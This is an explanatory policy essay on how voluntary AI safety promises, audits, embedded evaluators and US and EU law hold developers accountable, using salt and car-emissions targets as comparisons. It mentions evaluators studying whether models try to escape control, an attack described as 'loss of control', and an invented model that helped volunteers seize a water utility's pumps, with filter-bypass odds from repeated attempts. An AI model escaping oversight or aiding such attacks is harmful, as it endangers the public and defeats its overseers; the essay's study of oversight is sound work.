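Companies can also improve the measured result instead of the product. Carmakers measured carbon dioxide in a laboratory test, and over the years they learned how to get lower results. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that the average new car emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 40% more by 2015. Official emissions fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120 in that time, a cut of 29%. If those estimates are right, emissions on the road fell from about 185 grams to 168, a cut of only 9%. Most of this gap opened after the carmakers' voluntary promise had expired, so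 companies will game a legal limit too.

Someone therefore has to maintain the measure as well as the target. When officials changed the test procedure after the carmakers made their promise, the European Commission corrected the results by 0.7%, or about one gram, to keep them comparable. The gap between test results and performance on the road was much larger, and officials took much longer to deal with it.

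A target also draws effort away from whatever it leaves out. The carmakers' promise covered only carbon dioxide. Selling more diesel cars helped to meet the target because they emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than petrol cars, but they also put more nitrogen oxides into the air of European cities.

### How far AI resembles salt and cars

AI companies, like bakeries, can lose customers to a less careful rival, so a shared numerical target would help them too. It would also help outsiders notice when a company weakens its commitments, as they could when xAI dropped the specific thresholds in its draft policy.

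The disputed quantity is much harder to measure in AI than in food. Two laboratories that test the same loaf will agree closely on its salt content, whereas a dangerous model can pass a test like Pellworth's, with forty volunteers, by luck. Researchers also have decades of evidence linking salt to blood pressure and strokes, but nothing comparable linking a score on a biology test to the chance of an attack. A deployment threshold would resemble a salt target set when doctors only suspected that salt was harmful.

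AI companies could more easily promise numbers for things that are simple to count, such as the share of new models that outside evaluators test before release, or how many days they may take to report an incident. These promises would be useful because outsiders could check them. But they would resemble the alcohol labels more than a minimum price, because they would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

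The carmakers' target also differed from an AI threshold because it applied to an average. The carmakers could sell a few very dirty cars as long as they sold enough clean ones, because the effect on the climate depends on total emissions. But if one AI model helps someone poison a city's water, the harmlessness of other models doesn't make up for it. An AI threshold would therefore have to apply to every model, which makes it harder for companies to accept and leaves less room for errors in the test.

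Legislators also had time to react when carmakers fell behind, since one more year of high emissions does limited damage. A company might exceed an AI threshold with a single release, and the damage could come before anyone published a yearly report. The check would have to happen before release, just as carmakers must get cars approved before selling them.

The number would also need frequent revision. The Food Standards Agency planned to tighten its salt targets every two years, which was quick for a food regulator, but OpenAI's models reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold in less time than that.

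## Audits and legal liability for broken promises

European carmakers need official approval before selling a new type of car, but no American law requires anything similar for frontier AI models. Outsiders who doubt a developer's promises must therefore rely mostly on auditors, who can look inside the company, and on courts, which can punish some false claims. Both work best when the developer has made a specific promise.

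### What an auditor can establish

An auditor can check that a control exists, that it works, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Accountants who audit data security already separate the first two. A "Type 1" report covers whether a company had suitable controls on a given day, and a "Type 2" report covers whether they worked over a period of months.

Suppose an auditor visits Pellworth, the invented developer whose model helped eleven of forty volunteers take over a water utility's pumps. She finds the filter for attack requests running on the live system, with an engineer in charge of it, so the control exists. She then sends it 1,000 attack requests and it stops 940, which matches Pellworth's own figures, so the control works as documented.

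She will find it harder to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, partly because attackers can try more than once. If each request has a separate 6% chance of getting through, someone who sends twenty has a 71% chance of getting at least one answer. With a filter that stops 99 requests in 100, the chance would be 18%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so both figures may be too low. But she can't calculate whether 18% is low enough for a model that can attack a town's water supply. Pellworth's original policy set the standard by requiring the filter to stop 99 in 100. Without that requirement, she can only give her opinion, and another competent auditor might disagree.

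Under the White House accord, auditors assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Mondaq notes that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no rules on their independence or methods, and no duty to publish what they find. It also leaves open what the board must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could therefore hire an auditor by the December deadline and later tell the public only that the audit had gone well.

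If a statement leaves out a standard, an auditor could use the one in the company's own safety policy. That would work with a number like Pellworth's but less well with OpenAI's promise to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk. A company that expected to fail the audit could also change its policy beforehand.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Even with a clear standard, auditors may not report what they find. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

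Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee directly, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

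- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again, to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors.

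The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not say how much each one contributed. The plants also faced numerical limits and a regulator that could shut them down, so their operators had reason to fear an honest report. Honest auditors would probably have achieved less in an industry without such limits or such a regulator.

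### What AI companies could copy

The signatories of the accord choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did, and may pay them directly. They could easily copy the central fund by each paying a fixed share of the cost of all audits. They could also let a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the first evaluator's tests on the same version of a model.

Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and some specialise in particular risks. Paying for accuracy would be harder still, because nobody can measure the true probability that a model will help cause a disaster, whereas an engineer can check a chimney reading with a second probe.

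An AI evaluator may also have more to lose than an auditor in Gujarat. An auditor there who lost one plant as a client could seek work from hundreds of others. But if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped inviting an evaluator, it would lose access to much of what it exists to study, even if neither had ever paid it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go beyond ordinary audits by admitting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access to its staff and systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this, which is that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, but the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it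 monitors every use of a model by its own staff.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had begun to give METR "employee-like access" by 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built.

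Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stricter than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

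METR seems fairly independent financially. In August it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive without Anthropic's goodwill, at least for a while. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

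Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but Accenture is the hardest to call independent. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could still hurt a product that both companies sell.

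### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the accord.

The table compares the terms at the two companies, as far as the companies and evaluators have described them.

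| Evaluator | Company | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial tests, still at an early stage | More limited rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to escape control | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
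| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing on models used only internally |
| METR | OpenAI | Assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and of its monitoring | Details not announced |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

In September Altman promised access like an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit's access "is not comparable" to that. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment for the work and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

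Limits on interviews may matter as much as limits on documents. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

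Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. On 4 December, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

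Employees may hesitate to talk even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The dismissals give the remaining employees a reason to be careful, whichever account is true.

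OpenAI has some good reasons to restrict access. Evaluators can leak trade secrets or become a target for thieves, and METR disclosed two security incidents this year, though it believes no one obtained sensitive information. But these reasons don't fully explain why OpenAI gives METR less access than Anthropic does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

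Mowshowitz's verdict seems fair. He thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators and may well be meeting the accord, but has not kept Altman's promise. He can make that distinction because Altman's promise was fairly specific.

The two companies have announced only rights to examine models and publish findings, so an evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous can warn people but not stop the release. If Transluce finds something alarming in an OpenAI model that only employees use, it can tell the company's board-level safety committee but not the public.

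### When a broken promise is illegal

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main US consumer protection statute, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has followed since 1983, a company's claim is deceptive if it meets these conditions:

- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers.
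- Consumers who were acting reasonably would be misled.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It also treats a promise about continuing conduct, such as a line in a privacy policy, as a claim about what the company does.

Pellworth could therefore get into trouble with the FTC if it advertised that it never releases a model that helps eight or more of forty volunteers take over a water utility, and then released one that helped eleven. A utility choosing an AI supplier would care about that difference. If Pellworth had advertised only that it "takes safety seriously", the FTC would struggle to say what the claim meant, let alone show that it was false.

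Courts often treat such general statements as aspirations that no reasonable person would rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders. The company had been promoting its high ethical standards, but its chief executive resigned after an investigation into his expenses and his relationship with a contractor. The court held that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational", meaning that it describes how people should behave without guaranteeing that they always will.

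Massey Energy, a coal company, fared worse after an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. It had told investors that safety came first, but it had also published a rate of working days lost to injuries and said the rate was better than the industry average. Shareholders alleged that the figures were misleading, and in 2012 a federal judge let their case continue. The company's new owner later agreed to settle the case for $265 million.

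Both cases concerned securities law, which protects investors, but courts draw a similar line in consumer cases. Securities law may also become more relevant to AI companies as they sell shares to the public. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus.

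### Why the law rewards vagueness

The risk of being sued gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Suppose a company, Pellworth, would gain $5 million in goodwill from either a precise promise or a vague one. If Pellworth thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break the precise promise, and that this would cost $80 million in settlements and legal fees, the expected cost is $8 million. It would do better to make the vague promise, which hardly anyone could sue over.

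If the precise promise brought in $15 million because customers could rely on it, Pellworth would make it despite the legal risk. That risk also makes the promise more believable, as with any costly signal. But customers have to notice the difference between a precise promise and a vague one, and many readers of a headline about six companies signing a safety accord won't.

The law's penalties are also weaker than they look. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It typically obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2011, and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. A similar eight-year delay would be long relative to the pace of AI development.

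### Whether the accord could be enforced this way

A regulator could argue that the accord is enforceable under Section 5 even though it has no legal force of its own. The signatories published it, declared that their companies "are committed to doing this", and used it to reassure the public. A company that never intended to keep the promise, or did nothing while customers relied on it, would have misled people about its products.

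The argument is strongest for the milestones agreed on 3 December. If a company told customers in January that an external auditor was checking its models when it had not hired one, the FTC could show that the claim was false by checking for a contract. The argument is much weaker for promises of "robust" controls or of a board committee that a company only "will aim" to convene.

A company could also argue that the accord was a political statement made at the White House, not advertising, and that few people choose a chatbot because of it. This argument would be weaker if the company's sales staff had quoted the accord to customers. Whether or not the argument succeeded, the outcome would not add a threshold that the accord had left out.

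### The FTC inquiry

The FTC is investigating AI companies, in an inquiry that began before the accord. It confirmed this on 30 September, the day after the companies signed. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises news reports that the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the agency also plans to question top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that officials want to compare what the companies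 said with what they did.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also extends to METR. The FTC could learn a lot from METR, which has studied incidents at both companies. But if evaluators' notes regularly end up with regulators, companies may show evaluators less. The same problem would arise with any auditor, and the usual solution is to make the audit compulsory so that the company can't respond by refusing access.

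At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. It appears to have announced no finding by 4 December. The inquiry is therefore evidence that officials consider the companies' public claims worth checking, but not yet that any of those claims were false.

States have moved faster, with eight attorneys general suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws in mid-October. California sued in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI also faces a class action in San Francisco over the attack, under a California law against unauthorised computer access. The plaintiffs in that case don't have to show that OpenAI broke a promise, because such access can be illegal whatever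 the company has said about safety.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to choose and publish its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition sets the kind of disaster a developer must consider, but not how likely that disaster may be before the developer has to withhold the model.

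Under SB 53, a developer can also be penalized for making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk from its models or about whether it is following its framework. Claims made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Unlike the FTC, California doesn't have to show that a claim about the framework would have affected what consumers bought.

A Californian developer can still change its threshold, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Pellworth could therefore raise its threshold from eight volunteers to twelve, publish its reasons and release the model that let eleven succeed. People would at least know about the change, whereas before the law they might not have found out.

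New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Both laws punish false statements and require developers to write their own thresholds. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

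Illinois' SB 315 also appears to let developers set their own thresholds, while requiring independent audits. If so, auditors in Illinois will have a legal basis for their work but will still have to measure each company against a standard the company wrote.

These laws reduce the reward for vagueness but don't remove it. Large developers can no longer stay silent on the subject, but it is harder to prove that a developer broke a loosely worded framework than one with numbers like Pellworth's. Loose wording also carries no penalty unless officials decide that the framework fails to meet the law's requirements.

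### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice set their own risk tiers, but they must normally have independent outside evaluators assess their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

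Neither the Act nor the code sets a level of danger at which every developer must withhold a model. The main difference from the American laws is that a public authority can challenge the company's judgement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

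Suppose Pellworth's framework allowed the release of any model that helped fewer than thirty of the forty volunteers. Under SB 53, California would have little to punish if Pellworth published that threshold, released the model that helped eleven, and described both truthfully. European officials could tell Pellworth that thirty is far too many, but they would have to decide for themselves what number was low enough and defend it in court if Pellworth appealed.
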